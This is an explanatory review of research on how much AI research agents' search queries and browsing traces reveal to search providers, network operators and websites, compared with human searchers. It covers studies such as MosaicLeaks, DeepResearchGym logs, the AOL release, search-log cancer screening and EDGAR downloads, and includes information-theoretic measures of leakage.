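# Whether AI agents' query patterns reveal more intent than human researchers' searches

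## What an observer of searches can see and infer

A research agent is a large language model with a search tool. A user gives it a question in ordinary language, and the model chooses and runs its own searches and opens pages until it can write an answer. The searches and page visits pass through a search company's servers, an internet provider's network, and the websites themselves. The operators of these systems can record this activity, as they have long recorded human searching. Researchers in privacy and information retrieval (the study of search systems) have begun to ask what these records reveal about an agent's task, and whether they reveal more than records of a person's searches would.

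### One task, two records

For *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 research tasks, most of which mix the private files of invented companies with pages from the public web. One task is to find the year in which MediConn Solutions, a healthcare firm, tightened its password rules, the percentage by which unauthorised access attempts then fell, and the security company that reported that about the same percentage of newly observed web domains were malicious. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, sent three web queries and got every part right. The first query was "MediConn Solutions stringent password management policy introduction year". The second also named the company and was about a fall in "unauthorized access attempts" after the "2025 password policy". The third was for "security firms that report 20% of newly observed domains flagged as malicious".

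An outsider who sees only these three queries can infer a good deal. Two of them name the company and nearly state the questions in full. The third does not mention MediConn, and by itself it would look like ordinary curiosity about malware. But the searcher must have got the 20% figure from somewhere, and anyone who has just read the second query can guess that it is the size of the fall.

Gurung and colleagues did not record a person doing the same task, so the human example here is invented. Suppose an employee in MediConn's security office does it. She remembers the year and finds the percentage in a report on the company's own drive, so she doesn't need to search the web for either. She types "new domains malicious", opens two results, answers an email, looks up a train, and returns twenty minutes later with "20% new domains malicious report". Her trace (whatever part of a session an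 outsider can record) never names the company and is interrupted by a train timetable. She has revealed less than the agent did. A journalist without access to the files, who types the company's name into every query, might well reveal more.

### The agent's loop

The agent's three lines came from a loop with four steps in Gurung and colleagues' set-up. The model plans a batch of searches, some over the private files and some over the web. It chooses five documents based on the titles and snippets returned. It reads them in parallel and drafts a possible answer from each, with a confidence score. Then it accepts one of the answers, reads more documents, or returns to planning. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar description of research agents in general, which search, retrieve, extract, and repeat until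 the notes cover the subject, then synthesise.

*AgentIR* (2026) formalizes the search loop. At turn t, the model produces reasoning and an action, which is either a search or the final answer. It draws both from a probability distribution conditioned on the entire history so far, including the results of earlier searches. The model therefore chooses most queries after the first based on what it has already found.

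How much an agent's queries adapt to earlier results depends on its plan. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes agents that split a question into independent sub-queries at the start, agents that search in sequence, with each step depending on the last, and agents that explore a tree of options and backtrack. A batch of independent sub-queries shows all at once how the agent divided the problem, while a chain gradually reveals what the agent has learned. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns in conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time over more rounds.

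### Who can see what

An observer here is anyone who sees the trace but not the prompt, the model's reasoning or the final answer. This excludes the company that hosts an assistant, because it already has the prompt.

The search provider can read the text of each query. Gurung and colleagues place their observer in this position, where it sees every web query in order and nothing else, and note that a proxy, a logging layer or a browser extension would have the same view. DeepResearchGym, an open search service for agents, is a real example. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed its logs in *Agentic Search in the Wild*. Each of the 14.44 million requests came with its query text, the client's IP address, the number of documents requested, a timestamp and a few technical settings. The logs contain no clicks and no information on the model, its prompt or its memory. A person who clicks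 the third result shows the search engine what looked useful, whereas an agent receives the whole list through software and leaves no such sign.

The provider does know what results it returned, though, which helps it infer where the words in later queries came from. Ning and colleagues reran logged queries and found that on average 54% of the new words in a follow-up query had appeared in results from earlier in the session. This overlap does not prove that the results prompted the words, and the count misses paraphrases. Still, a word that appears in no earlier result must often have come from a source the provider cannot see: the user's prompt, the model's own knowledge or, as with MediConn's 20%, a private file.

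Jeong and colleagues assume that a network operator, such as an internet provider or an employer's firewall, sees the names of the sites the agent contacts, the order and timing of the visits, and the size of the data packets. Encryption hides the queries, full addresses and page contents. The site names are visible because the lookup of a site and the opening handshake of an encrypted connection commonly carry them unencrypted. Encrypted lookups, a VPN or Tor could hide some or all of them, but Jeong and colleagues assume the user has none of these. They also assume the agent runs on the user's own machine. If it runs in a vendor's data centre, the user's internet provider sees little more than a connection to the vendor.

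The website sees only the part of the session that takes place on its own pages, but in much finer detail. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes four layers of data that a site can record without installing anything on the visitor's machine: the timing of requests, the encryption handshake, the form of the web requests, and behaviour inside the page. For the last of these, *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) logs the time of every mouse movement, click, keystroke and scroll, along with a browser flag that helps to separate real input from events produced by a script. In the MediConn task, the security company whose report held the answer would have all this data for one visit to one report, but no reason to connect the visit with MediConn.

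### Four separate inferences

An observer in any of these positions can try to infer whether an agent is searching, which model it is, what it is trying to find out and how, or what the answer is for. Inferring one of these often doesn't help with inferring the others.

*FP-Agent* (2026) found that browsing agents jumped straight to where they clicked without moving the pointer, which separates them well from people. This does not reveal what an agent is looking for, because it jumps to a link in the same way whether it is reading about passwords or about cancer. Agents are also not always faster than people. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) comes closest to a paired record of the two, with 12 participants, a range of simple bots and several agents doing the same three shopping tasks on a test site. The median gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents and 0.6 seconds for people, while whole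 visits took about as long (44 and 39 seconds, respectively). The paper treats such timings as unreliable evidence because they are easy to alter.

An observer might also be able to tell models apart by how often they search. Amani and colleagues gave several models the same 1,000 prompts and found that GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Such a marked habit might be a stable trait that identifies the searcher, but it may come from the product as much as from the model. When the team gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, the number of prompts on which it searched fell from 634 to 478.

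The question is what the searcher is trying to find out in this task, and the strategy is the plan for finding it, including what the searcher will do next. The literature tends to call all of this "intent", but papers define the word differently. Gurung and colleagues count "intent leakage" when an observer can list the agent's research questions. Ning and colleagues define a session's intent as one of three broad types: looking up a fact, learning a procedure, or reasoning something through. An observer could identify the type correctly without knowing the question. Below, "intent" covers question, strategy and purpose, and the specific term is used where the difference matters.

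Purpose is the hardest to infer, because one question can serve many purposes. Jeong and colleagues give the example of a research agent that visits clinic websites, support forums and medical sites for a user with a question about reproductive health. An observer can tell the subject from these sites, but not whether the user is a patient, a patient's sister, a nursing student or a reporter. The purpose is the user's, and the agent's prompt may contain only the instruction, without the reason for it.

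### Measuring leakage

Information theory offers a way to put these inferences on one scale. Let G stand for whatever the observer wants to guess, for instance the question, and T for the trace. The observer's uncertainty before seeing the trace is the entropy of G,

H(G) = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g),

where the sum runs over the candidates g and p(g) is the probability of each. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Leakage is the average fall in that uncertainty once the observer has the trace:

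I(G;T) = H(G) − H(G|T).

Suppose an observer starts with eight questions, all equally likely. That is log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. If the trace rules out six and leaves the other two equally likely, 1 bit remains, so 2 of the 3 bits have leaked. (The definition speaks of an average because a single odd trace can leave an observer less certain than before.)

In the sample that Ning and colleagues labelled, 88.6% of sessions were fact-seeking, so an observer who always guessed "fact-seeking" would be right that often without reading a query. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of leakage until we know how well the observer would have done by guessing blind. The entropy of the three session types in that sample is about 0.6 bits, which is the most any trace could leak about the type.

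A session is a series of queries, and Bayes' rule gives the way to add them up:

P(g | q₁, …, qₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(q₁ | g) × P(q₂ | g, q₁) × … × P(qₙ | g, q₁, …, qₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of a query given the candidate question and all the queries before it. (A search provider can also condition on the results.) Treating an agent's queries as independent evidence can overstate or understate what they reveal together. One agent in Ning and colleagues' logs searched for "Handi-Snacks parent company" and then for "Who owns Handi-Snacks". Suppose questions A and B were equally likely at first, and the first query is four times as likely under A as under B. The observer should then give A a probability of 80%. If the second query only rewords the first, and is about equally likely under either question given the first, the probability should stay at 80%. An observer who counts it as new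 evidence will calculate odds of sixteen to one, or 94%. With the MediConn queries, the same method would understate the evidence, because the query about malicious domains reveals almost nothing alone but much more when combined with the query before it. Gurung and colleagues call this gain from combining queries the mosaic effect.

To use the rule, an observer must know how a searcher of this kind would search for each candidate question. If the searcher is an agent, the observer can estimate this by running a similar agent on known questions and using its recorded searches, or proxy traces, as a guide, as Jeong and colleagues did. The observer cannot do this with a particular human stranger.

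The same mathematics limits how much a trace can reveal about purpose. Let U be the user's purpose and C everything the user's side gave the agent, including the prompt, the earlier conversation and any files. If U can affect the trace T only through C, then I(U;T) ≤ I(U;C), so the agent's searches cannot reveal more about the purpose than the material it was given. This limit does not apply to a person doing her own searches, since her reasons can affect any query she types. The limit looks like an advantage of delegation, but the advantage shrinks as the context grows. Amani and colleagues could trace about 30% of the words in first-round queries to the user's latest message and about 80% to the conversation history, so some words must be traceable to both. A remark made ten messages earlier may thus end up in a query. The limit also fails when the trace includes information about the user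 that did not pass through the agent, such as a home IP address or the hour of the request.

### More revealing per what?

Suppose a person leaks 1 bit about her question in two queries and an agent leaks 2 bits in ten. The agent reveals twice as much per task but less than half as much per query (0.2 bits against 0.5). Both comparisons are correct, so someone could argue either side by choosing the convenient one. The same reversal occurs in real data. When Gurung and colleagues trained their model purely for task success, its web queries rose from 3.8 to 7.4 per task, and the share of tasks that leaked private facts rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. Leakage therefore grew per task but, on a rough division, fell per query.

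The task is the natural unit for someone deciding whether to hand a job to an agent, and it is easier to mark out for agents than for people. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder et al., 2026) defines an agent's run as everything it does in response to one initial query, whereas a human search session is whatever a user types within a window of time, and may span several tabs and errands. An observer who sees only a log may still have to infer where an agent's run begins and ends. Ning and colleagues' 3.97 million sessions came from 558 IP addresses, about 7,100 sessions per address, often with several running in parallel. They had to train a classifier to decide which queries belonged together.

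Even per task, the comparison can be unfair because the two searchers may not end up with equally good answers. A person who gives up after two queries reveals little but also learns little. A fair comparison would measure how much each searcher reveals to reach an answer of equal quality, and the amount of searching is not a reliable guide to quality. *LongSearchEval* (2026) ran 16 models on 100 search tasks each. The average number of distinct pages opened per task ranged from 7.7 to 18.4 across models, and the number of distinct sites from 4.7 to 9.2. Yet none of eleven measures of search behaviour had a correlation above 0.14 with either of the two outcome scores. The answers therefore have to be graded, but studies that record search traces seldom grade the answers of both people and agents on the same task. Most comparisons must therefore be per query or per task, and each one below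 is labelled accordingly.

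## How much people's searches reveal

Observers have learned names, illnesses and investment interests from records of people's searches. But much of the evidence comes from months of one person's searches, while an agent's trace may cover a single task. A fair comparison has to separate what one search reveals from what only a long history reveals.

### Months of searches

In August 2006 AOL published about twenty million queries from more than 650,000 users for researchers. The file covered three months, although UPI's *AOL snafu disrupts Georgia woman's life* (2006) reports two. AOL had replaced names with numbers, but each user kept the same number throughout the file. Within days the New York Times identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, by checking her search terms against phone-book listings. "Those are my searches," she said when the newspaper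 read some of them to her, according to iTnews's *AOL user identified from search records*.

The shared number mattered more than any single query because it linked each user's searches. Picking out one of roughly 300 million Americans takes about 28 bits of information. A search for a plumber in a town of 10,000 people suggests that the searcher lives there, which supplies about 15 bits. If she also looks up relatives with a surname that one person in a thousand has, that adds 10 more bits and leaves about ten candidates. The AOL case shows that people can be identified this way, but not how often, because reporters could look for an easy case among 650,000 histories.

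Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016), in *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Using Signals From Web Search Logs*, tested whether symptom searches could give early warning of pancreatic cancer. They used Bing's search logs, which held up to 18 months of queries and clicks from each browser under an anonymous identifier. They had no medical records, so they looked for people who typed something like "Just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer". They found 3,203, of whom 1,072 had searched for a relevant symptom earlier. The comparison group was 3,025,046 people who had searched for the same kinds of symptom but never for pancreatic cancer. The team discarded data from the last week before the diagnosis query and trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups, on the earlier data.

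With only one false alarm allowed per 100,000 people in the comparison group, the classifier caught 52 of the 1,072 people in the cancer group and wrongly flagged 30 others. A searcher picked at random from this sample had about a 1 in 2,800 chance of belonging to the cancer group, while a flagged searcher had a 63% chance. For people who weren't flagged, the chance hardly changed. The flag therefore reduces uncertainty about who is in the cancer group by only about 4% on average, even though it reveals a great deal about the 82 people flagged. With one false alarm allowed per 100 people, the classifier caught about 30% of the cancer group but also wrongly flagged some 30,000 people in the comparison group, which made each flag nearly worthless.

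The order of the searches helped the classifier. A search for back pain counted against cancer, presumably because back pain is common and has many causes, but back pain followed by yellowing skin or eyes counted in favour of it. This is the mosaic effect in a human record, built up from symptom searches that stretched over 109 days on average. Among the 337 members of the cancer group with long enough records, the classifier at its strictest setting caught nearly as many people 21 weeks before the diagnosis query (6.5%) as one week before (7.1%).

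The labels are statements people typed into a search box, not confirmed diagnoses. They look plausible because more than 40% of the cancer group searched for treatments in the weeks that followed, compared with 0.5% of the comparison group at any time. White and Horvitz (2016) took the same approach to lung cancer in *Evaluation of the Feasibility of Screening Patients for Early Signs*.

The classifier infers the illness behind the searcher's questions, which she may not know she has, while each query more or less states the question itself. An agent asked to read about back pain could not reveal as much unless its prompt, its memory or the user's other tasks connected the back pain with the other symptoms.

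### The same companies every quarter

Investors who read company filings resemble a research agent more than people who look up their symptoms do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes these filings on its EDGAR website, which logs the time and IP address of every download. In *IQ from IP*, Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2020) matched IP addresses from 2004 to 2015 with investment firms. They focused on filings in which a company's insiders (its executives and directors) report their own trades in its shares.

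An institution that downloaded such a filing on a company in one quarter was 41.3 percentage points more likely to download one on the same company in the next, against a base rate of 4.8%. For filings by a particular insider, the increase was 18.7 points. An observer of these logs could therefore predict what an institution will look up next, which is part of its strategy, without knowing its reasons. A single agent run gives an observer no history from earlier quarters, but a user who gives an agent the same task every week would create a similar record.

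Chen and colleagues also linked the downloads to trades. When an institution bought shares after looking up an insider's purchase, those shares beat others that institutions bought by 3 percentage points a quarter, after adjustment for risk. The shares it sold after looking up an insider's sale did 1.9 points worse than others that institutions sold. In one example, an insider's sale appeared on the SEC's site on 30 July 2013. A fund manager downloaded the filing the next day, and on 1 August he sold an unusually large part of his own holding.

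A download shows that a manager is looking into an insider's trades, but not what the manager will do with the information. The researchers needed both the downloads and the trades to find these returns. Institutions also looked up insiders' purchases and then decided not to buy, and those shares tended to do less well. The log entry looks the same in either case. Chen and colleagues point out that a manager could call the company and learn that an insider had sold shares only to pay for a holiday home. That call could settle the decision but leave no trace on EDGAR.

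*Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, another study of EDGAR traffic, found that searches predict returns, especially for companies with long filings and for addresses that search current and old filings at the same time. The proposed explanation is that reading filings takes effort, so the amount investors do reveals what they expect of a company. This comes closer to showing purpose, but it is a tendency across many investors and does not let an observer work out what a particular one intends.

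An observer cannot tell from an IP address and a time whether a person or a program fetched a file. Volume is the obvious clue, because nobody reads thousands of filings in a day. Excluding addresses above a daily download limit would remove the largest scripts, but it would also remove a big office whose analysts share one address. It would still count a script that fetches ten filings each morning, or an agent that opens a handful for one task, as a person. If the observer only wants to know an institution's interests, the distinction may not matter much, because a script that checks the same twenty companies every day reveals those interests as well as an analyst does.

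### One query at a time

Without a history, an observer has much less to work with. In the experiments of Oh, Li and Hopper (2017), in *Fingerprinting Keywords in Search Queries over Tor*, the observer cannot even read the query. The user searches through Tor, a network that passes encrypted traffic through a series of relays, and the observer records the size, direction and timing of the data between the user and the first relay. The attack has three steps:

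1. Pick out the traffic that belongs to a search engine.
2. Decide whether the query is on a list that the observer has drawn up in advance.
3. Name the query.

To prepare, the observer runs each query on the list many times and records the traffic. These recordings, called proxy traces, work even when the observer knows nothing about the person, because the most informative part of the traffic is the results page. Google returns much the same page for "pizza" whoever searches for it.

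In step 1, the classifier recognised 98.6% of Google searches when tested against 100,000 other traces, with no false alarms. Naming the query was much harder. In their abstract, Oh and colleagues report 48% accuracy for a list of 300 popular queries, but the body of the paper gives that figure for a list of 100, with 40,000 other queries in the background. With 100 real queries from the AOL file on the list, the attack named the right one in 29% of cases against a background of 50,000 other queries, and in 19% against 80,000. This is still substantial leakage, since a blind guess from a list of 100 is right 1% of the time. But the attack can only name queries on the list, and most of what people search for will not be on it.

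Part of the leak in the main experiments came from Google sending suggestions and early results as the user typed, which produced a burst of traffic for each letter. With JavaScript switched off, which stops these bursts, accuracy fell from 48% to 17%. An agent that submits a finished query through software would probably produce traffic more like that seen without JavaScript, so a person's query may reveal more than an agent's to an observer of encrypted traffic.

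Even an observer who can read a query has to infer the question behind it, and people phrase the same question differently. Abu Onq, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Modeling Heterogeneous Search Behavior*, gave 64 people the same six tasks, such as finding a chicken soup recipe or working out how to recycle a car battery. Participants wrote their first query for each task before seeing any search engine suggestions, producing 384 queries. Age was the most consistent predictor of how people searched. Participants over 50 wrote longer queries and added more words of their own, and in interviews they described planning their criteria in advance. Younger participants more often relied on the search engine to fill the gaps. One said that "Google usually guesses what you need". Harder tasks also led to longer and more varied queries.

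This variation makes an observer's estimate less certain. Let s stand for a searcher's habits. An observer who doesn't know them has to average over all the habits the searcher might have:

P(q | g) = Σ P(s) × P(q | g, s).

A short query is a strong clue to what someone wants if she is known to always spell out her criteria, but a weak one if she might be someone who never does. A long search history helps an observer because it shows the searcher's habits as well as her interests. Differences in how people write queries also reduce the searcher's privacy, because a long query with careful punctuation is some evidence of her age.

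Abu Onq and colleagues also tested how well a language model could write queries in place of their participants. They scored each generated query by how close its meaning was to the real one, with higher scores meaning a closer match. The score was 0.11 with no information about the participant, 0.37 with her age, gender and language background, and 0.68 with a transcript of her interview as well. The last score may be too high because the interviews covered why participants chose their words, and Abu Onq and colleagues acknowledge that a transcript could give away the answer. They present the exercise as a sanity check rather than a full evaluation. Still, the low score without personal information suggests that asking a model to imitate people in general reveals little about how a particular stranger will phrase a search.

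Clicks make up for some of this. Suppose someone types "mercury", and an observer thinks the planet and the metal are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If nine in ten of the person's relevant past searches were about astronomy, the uncertainty falls to about 0.5 bits. A click on a page about planetary orbits then removes most of the rest. Paparrizos and colleagues used Bing logs that recorded which results people selected, and their classifier's inputs included the topics of those pages. If an agent reads search results through software, an observer would have no clicks to use.

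### What people leave out

People also leave a good deal out of their search logs unintentionally. Of the 3,203 searchers who announced a diagnosis in the cancer study, 2,131 had no earlier symptom search in the log. Some may have gone straight to a doctor, and others may have searched on a different device, which the log would miss because its identifier tracked a browser rather than a person. On a shared family computer, by contrast, two people's symptoms end up in one history.

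Prior knowledge has a similar effect. A person who already knows part of the answer searches only for the rest, and an observer has to guess what she already knew. The MediConn employee remembered the year her company changed its password rules and never typed the company's name. The fund manager's phone call is another example. In both cases, the missing step may be the one that would explain the other searches.

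An observer also has to decide which searches belong together. Oh and colleagues point out that Tor users may have other pages open or be listening to music while they search, and that nothing tells the observer when a search begins. Someone watching encrypted traffic therefore has to separate it into individual queries before trying to identify any of them. This is easier for someone who can read the queries, but a rule such as the one Paparrizos and colleagues used, which ends a session after a 30-minute gap, can still group searches made for different purposes.

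### What an agent's trace would have to show

None of these studies measured how well an observer can state a person's question after one research session. The AOL case was about identity, the cancer study about an illness, the EDGAR work about what an institution will look up next, and the Tor attack about picking a single query from a list. The odds of guessing correctly by chance differ widely among them, so their success rates can't serve as a baseline for agents.

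An agent's trace counts as more revealing only if it helps an observer improve on a blind guess more than a person's trace does. The observer has to guess the same thing about both searchers, on the same task and from the same position, and the searchers' answers should be about equally good.

The comparison between agents and people could come out differently for the question being asked than for the purpose behind it. An agent that spells out a technical question in full may well reveal more of the question than a person who types two vague words, without revealing any more about why its user asked.

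The comparison also depends on how much of a person's search record the observer has. A single agent run might reveal more than one of her search sessions but less than her full search history. In that case, if she has one sensitive task, she would be better off doing the search herself when the observer cannot link it to her other searches. If the observer already has months of her searches, she would be better off using an agent, provided the observer cannot tell that the agent's searches are hers. The observer can also build up a history from her agents' tasks if they all come from one home IP address.

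An agent's searches are most likely to reveal more than a person's where the person's searches leave gaps. If the agent looks up facts that its user already knows, works without interruption and never phones anyone, its trace will contain steps that a person's would lack. Those extra steps reveal more only if they help an observer choose between the possible questions or purposes.

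## How many queries agents make, how fast and in what order

Agents differ widely in how many queries they make, and so in how much their queries can reveal. A few runs contain more than a hundred queries for one question, while some agents answer most questions without searching. A long trace isn't always informative either, because many of its queries may repeat earlier ones.

### The DeepResearchGym logs

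The broadest evidence comes from the DeepResearchGym logs that Ning and colleagues analysed. The logs cover June to December 2025 and average about 3.6 requests per session. A single query made up 47.77% of sessions, and 90% of the rest contained ten or fewer.

For people, Ning and colleagues cite studies of web search logs from 1999 and 2014. People averaged 1.7 queries per session, and 77.6% of their sessions had only one. The agents sent about twice as many queries per session, but the two groups did not have the same tasks, and the people used older search engines.

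Studies of people usually end a session after 30 minutes without a query, whereas Ning and colleagues ended agents' sessions after 10. They also started a new session whenever their classifier judged that a query did not belong with the latest query of any open session. The shorter limit made little difference, since fewer than 1% of the query pairs that the classifier linked were more than ten minutes apart. The classifier's mistakes may matter more. It may split one long task in two when an agent turns to a sub-question that looks unrelated to the last one, or merge the sessions of two agents behind the same address who are researching the same subject.

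The 14.44 million requests came from 25 countries, and 2.49 million of them arrived in the busiest week. The logs don't record which models ran behind the 558 addresses, so we can't tell how many different agents they cover or whether a few heavy users determine the averages. To check whether the clients were mostly running standard tests, Ning and colleagues compared a sample of a million queries with questions from four well-known benchmarks, and fewer than 0.4% closely resembled any of them. The queries therefore cover varied subjects, but they may come from similar software.

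The agents also wrote long queries. In a labelled sample of sessions with two to ten queries, queries averaged 7.6 words in fact-seeking sessions, 10.6 in how-to sessions and 12.7 in sessions that called for reasoning. Amani and colleagues give two to four words as typical for people. All three types of session averaged about four queries, so the reasoning sessions exposed more text without containing more searches.

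### Chat assistants, small agents and research systems

In the conversations with everyday chat assistants that Amani and colleagues collected, only about 3% to 6% of exchanges on each platform involved a web search, although the share was rising. When an assistant did search, it sent an average of 1.80 queries on Claude, 2.63 on DeepSeek, 3.07 on ChatGPT and 4.55 on Grok. Claude's average is close to the human average of 1.7, but it is per message, and a conversation can contain several messages that lead to searches.

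Whether a model sends several queries at once also depends on the product. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek did so in their own apps, but when Amani and colleagues used models from the same companies through APIs, only the OpenAI model did. An observer who has learned how a model searches in one product may therefore be wrong about the same company's model in another.

Some small agents hardly search. For their Agentic Search Queryset (ASQ), Pezzuti and colleagues recorded three open agents trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to search: Search-R1 with 3 billion parameters, Search-R1 with 7 billion, and AutoRefine with 3 billion. They gave the agents factual questions, questions that combine several facts, and open-ended research questions, with two search set-ups. The agents averaged fewer than two searches per question in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent, question set and search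 set-up.

That measure may understate how often the larger agent searched, perhaps because the paper numbers the steps of a trace from zero. Dividing the agent's total searches by the number of questions gives 1.9 to 3.1 searches per question. By either measure, the two smaller agents searched about once per question or less. In one setting, the smaller Search-R1 made 284 searches for 7,405 questions, so it answered at least 96% of them without searching, and a search provider would have learned nothing about those.

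A few runs were much longer than these averages, and the longest had 186 steps. According to earlier work that Pezzuti and colleagues cite, people usually give up after two or three reformulations. An agent without a stopping rule can keep going, and it may do so on the questions it is failing to answer.

| Searcher | Average queries | Counted per | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in older web logs | 1.7 | session | studies cited by Ning and colleagues |
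| DeepResearchGym clients | about 3.6 | session | Ning and colleagues |
| Claude, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Grok | 1.80, 2.63, 3.07, 4.55 | message that led to a search | Amani and colleagues |
| Small open agents | 0.04 to 3.1 | question | Pezzuti and colleagues |
| Small model, before and after training for task success | 3.8, 7.4 | research task | Gurung and colleagues |

The claim that agents search far more than people fits deep-research systems best. In *LongSearchEval*, the busiest model opened an average of about 18 different pages per task. But even for these systems, the comparison is with an ordinary human session of 1.7 searches. A person writing a report on the same subject would also search far more than that, perhaps over several days.

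### What a repeated query adds

More queries help an observer identify an agent's question when each one is more likely under the true question than under the alternatives, given what the observer has already seen. Suppose the agent could be researching any of 1,000 equally likely questions, and it sends ten queries, each twice as likely under the true question as under any other. Each query doubles the odds on the true question, so all ten multiply them by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The odds rise from 1 to 999 to 1,024 to 999, which is a probability of about 51%.

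Now suppose three of the ten queries are near-duplicates that add nothing. The other seven multiply the odds by only 2⁷ = 128, and the true question ends up with a probability of about 11%. If the observer had started with even odds, ten informative queries would have given 1,024 to 1 (99.9%) and seven would have given 128 to 1 (99.2%), so the duplicates would hardly have mattered. Repetition protects the searcher most when the observer starts with many candidates.

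The measure of leakage introduced earlier can be split up query by query:

I(G; q₁, …, qₙ) = I(G; q₁) + I(G; q₂ | q₁) + … + I(G; qₙ | q₁, …, qₙ₋₁).

No term on the right can be negative, so on average an extra query cannot hurt an observer who interprets it correctly and knows which session it belongs to. But a term can be zero, and the sum cannot exceed the observer's initial uncertainty. For 1,000 equally likely questions, that uncertainty is about 10 bits. If the first three queries reveal 9 bits, the next fifty can add only 1 more in total.

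Three duplicates in ten queries is realistic. Ning and colleagues classed 32% of the moves from one query to the next as repetition, and a session of ten queries has nine such moves, so about three would be repeats. The repeated queries also returned mostly the same documents. On average, 78% of the documents returned for either query in a repeated pair were returned for both.

An observer can sometimes learn from a repeated query. If the first query might have been a stray one, the repeat suggests that the searcher was serious about it. A search provider also knows what results it returned the first time, so it can guess that the agent didn't find what it needed. From this the provider learns something about the agent's strategy, including the chance that it will try the same thing again, but little about the question it is researching.

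A large volume of queries can reveal little, as studies of search programs from before language models show. *Automated Gathering of Web Information* (Jansen, Mullen and colleagues, 2006) examined logs from the search engines Excite and AltaVista for 1997 to 2002. The researchers had no sure way to tell programs from people, so they treated every session with more than 100 queries as an agent's. That cutoff guaranteed a high volume in their sample, so the volume is not evidence of how much agents searched in general.

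After Jansen and colleagues merged identical queries, 331 of the 2,717 AltaVista sessions shrank to a single query. About 30% of the AltaVista queries they sorted by topic had no recognisable topic, and most of these were strings of unrelated words, such as "abaciscus OR intradural OR swinehead OR washman OR unparcel". The researchers think these strings came from companies checking how websites ranked. Hundreds of such queries would convince an observer that a program was searching and might suggest what business its owner was in, but they would not reveal a question, because there probably wasn't one.

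### Narrowing, broadening, pivoting and repeating

The order of an agent's queries matters because some changes from one query to the next reveal more than others. Ning and colleagues had a language model compare each query with the one before it and sort the change into one of four types.

| Change | Share of moves | Documents in common | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivoting to another aspect | 37% | 7% | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels", then "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" |
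| Repeating | 32% | 78% | "Handi-Snacks parent company", then "Who owns Handi-Snacks" |
| Narrowing | 22% | 23% | "Recent climate data Durban", then "Average temperature in Durban 2025" |
| Broadening | 9% | 23% | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship", then "Hitler's dictatorship" |

Pivots probably reveal the most about strategy, because each one exposes another part of the plan. The first Oberoi query could come from someone who only wants an address, but the second gives an observer reason to suspect that the searcher is building a profile of the company. Narrowing reveals more about the question, since it adds a limit such as a date or a place. In the Durban example, the observer learns that "climate data" meant temperature and which year the searcher wanted.

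Broadening adds less than any other move except repetition, at least in the example, where every word of the second query was already in the first. But it helps predict the next move. Nearly half of the broadening moves were immediately followed by a narrowing one, so a shortened query often means the agent is about to try a different detail.

The mix depends on the type of session. In sessions that called for reasoning, 48% of moves were pivots and 18% were repeats. In fact-seeking sessions, 36% were pivots and 34% were repeats, and the share of repeats rose to 43% by the ninth step. Ten queries about a complicated question will therefore tend to reveal more than ten queries for a hard-to-find fact. GPT-5-nano assigned the labels, which could contain systematic mistakes. A second model's labels matched on 95% of a sample of 2,000 pairs, so frequent random errors are unlikely, but both models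 could share the same mistakes.

The agents that Pezzuti and colleagues recorded behaved differently, adding or removing words mainly in the first few steps. After that, they tended to alternate between substantially rewriting the query and returning to an earlier one. This pattern was almost the same with the better of the two search set-ups, so it seems to come from the agent rather than the results it received.

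On the open-ended research questions, agents repeated a query word for word 5% of the time, compared with 12% for people. The 32% repetition rate in the DeepResearchGym logs also counts rewordings with the same meaning, like the two Handi-Snacks queries, so it need not conflict with the 5%. An observer who deletes only exact duplicates would leave most of the repetition in place and could become far too confident about what the question is.

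### Where the new words come from

To trace an agent's new words to its earlier search results, Ning and colleagues took four steps:

1. Take the distinct words of a query, leaving out very common ones such as "the".
2. Remove the words that were also in the query just before it. The rest count as new.
3. Rerun the earlier queries in the session and collect all the text they return.
4. Work out what share of the new words appears in that text.

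In the two Oberoi queries, the new words are "parent" and "company". If the results for the first query contained "company" but not "parent", the score would be 50%. The average over all moves is 54%, and it falls to 49% if only the results of the latest query count, so most of the overlap is with what the agent has just received.

Ning and colleagues scored queries with no new words as 0%, although there was nothing to trace, and this pulls the average down. An exact repeat always gets 0%, and repeats as a group scored only 21%. Without repeats, the average for the other three types, weighted by how common they are, is about 70%. Other features of the method push the figure up. A word counts as new if it was missing from the last query, even if the agent had used it two queries earlier, and long web pages contain many words that match by chance.

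A search provider can partly make up for the missing clicks by looking at which words from the results an agent uses in its next query. If a results page mentions a company's founder, its debts and a lawsuit, and the next query contains "lawsuit", the provider can guess which part was useful.

Queries also tend to become more specific as a session goes on. Amani and colleagues had language models rate how precisely each query specified a time, a place and a named person or thing, and all three ratings rose from one round of searching to the next. An observer who sees only a chat assistant's last query may therefore learn more than one who sees only its first. But repeats become more common in a long fact-seeking session, so the last few queries may reveal almost nothing new.

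### People and agents on the same tasks

Two studies gave people and agents the same tasks and the same means of searching, which allows a fairer comparison than the logs do. Neither study tried to infer intent from the traces.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared how people and models answered questions about 800 PDF documents using the same keyword search tool. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the human participants both got 82.2% right. The people reached about 50% accuracy with their first query, while Gemini reached about 12% and needed several more queries to catch up. An agent may therefore send more queries than a person to reach the same accuracy, and the search provider can see every query, including the failed ones.

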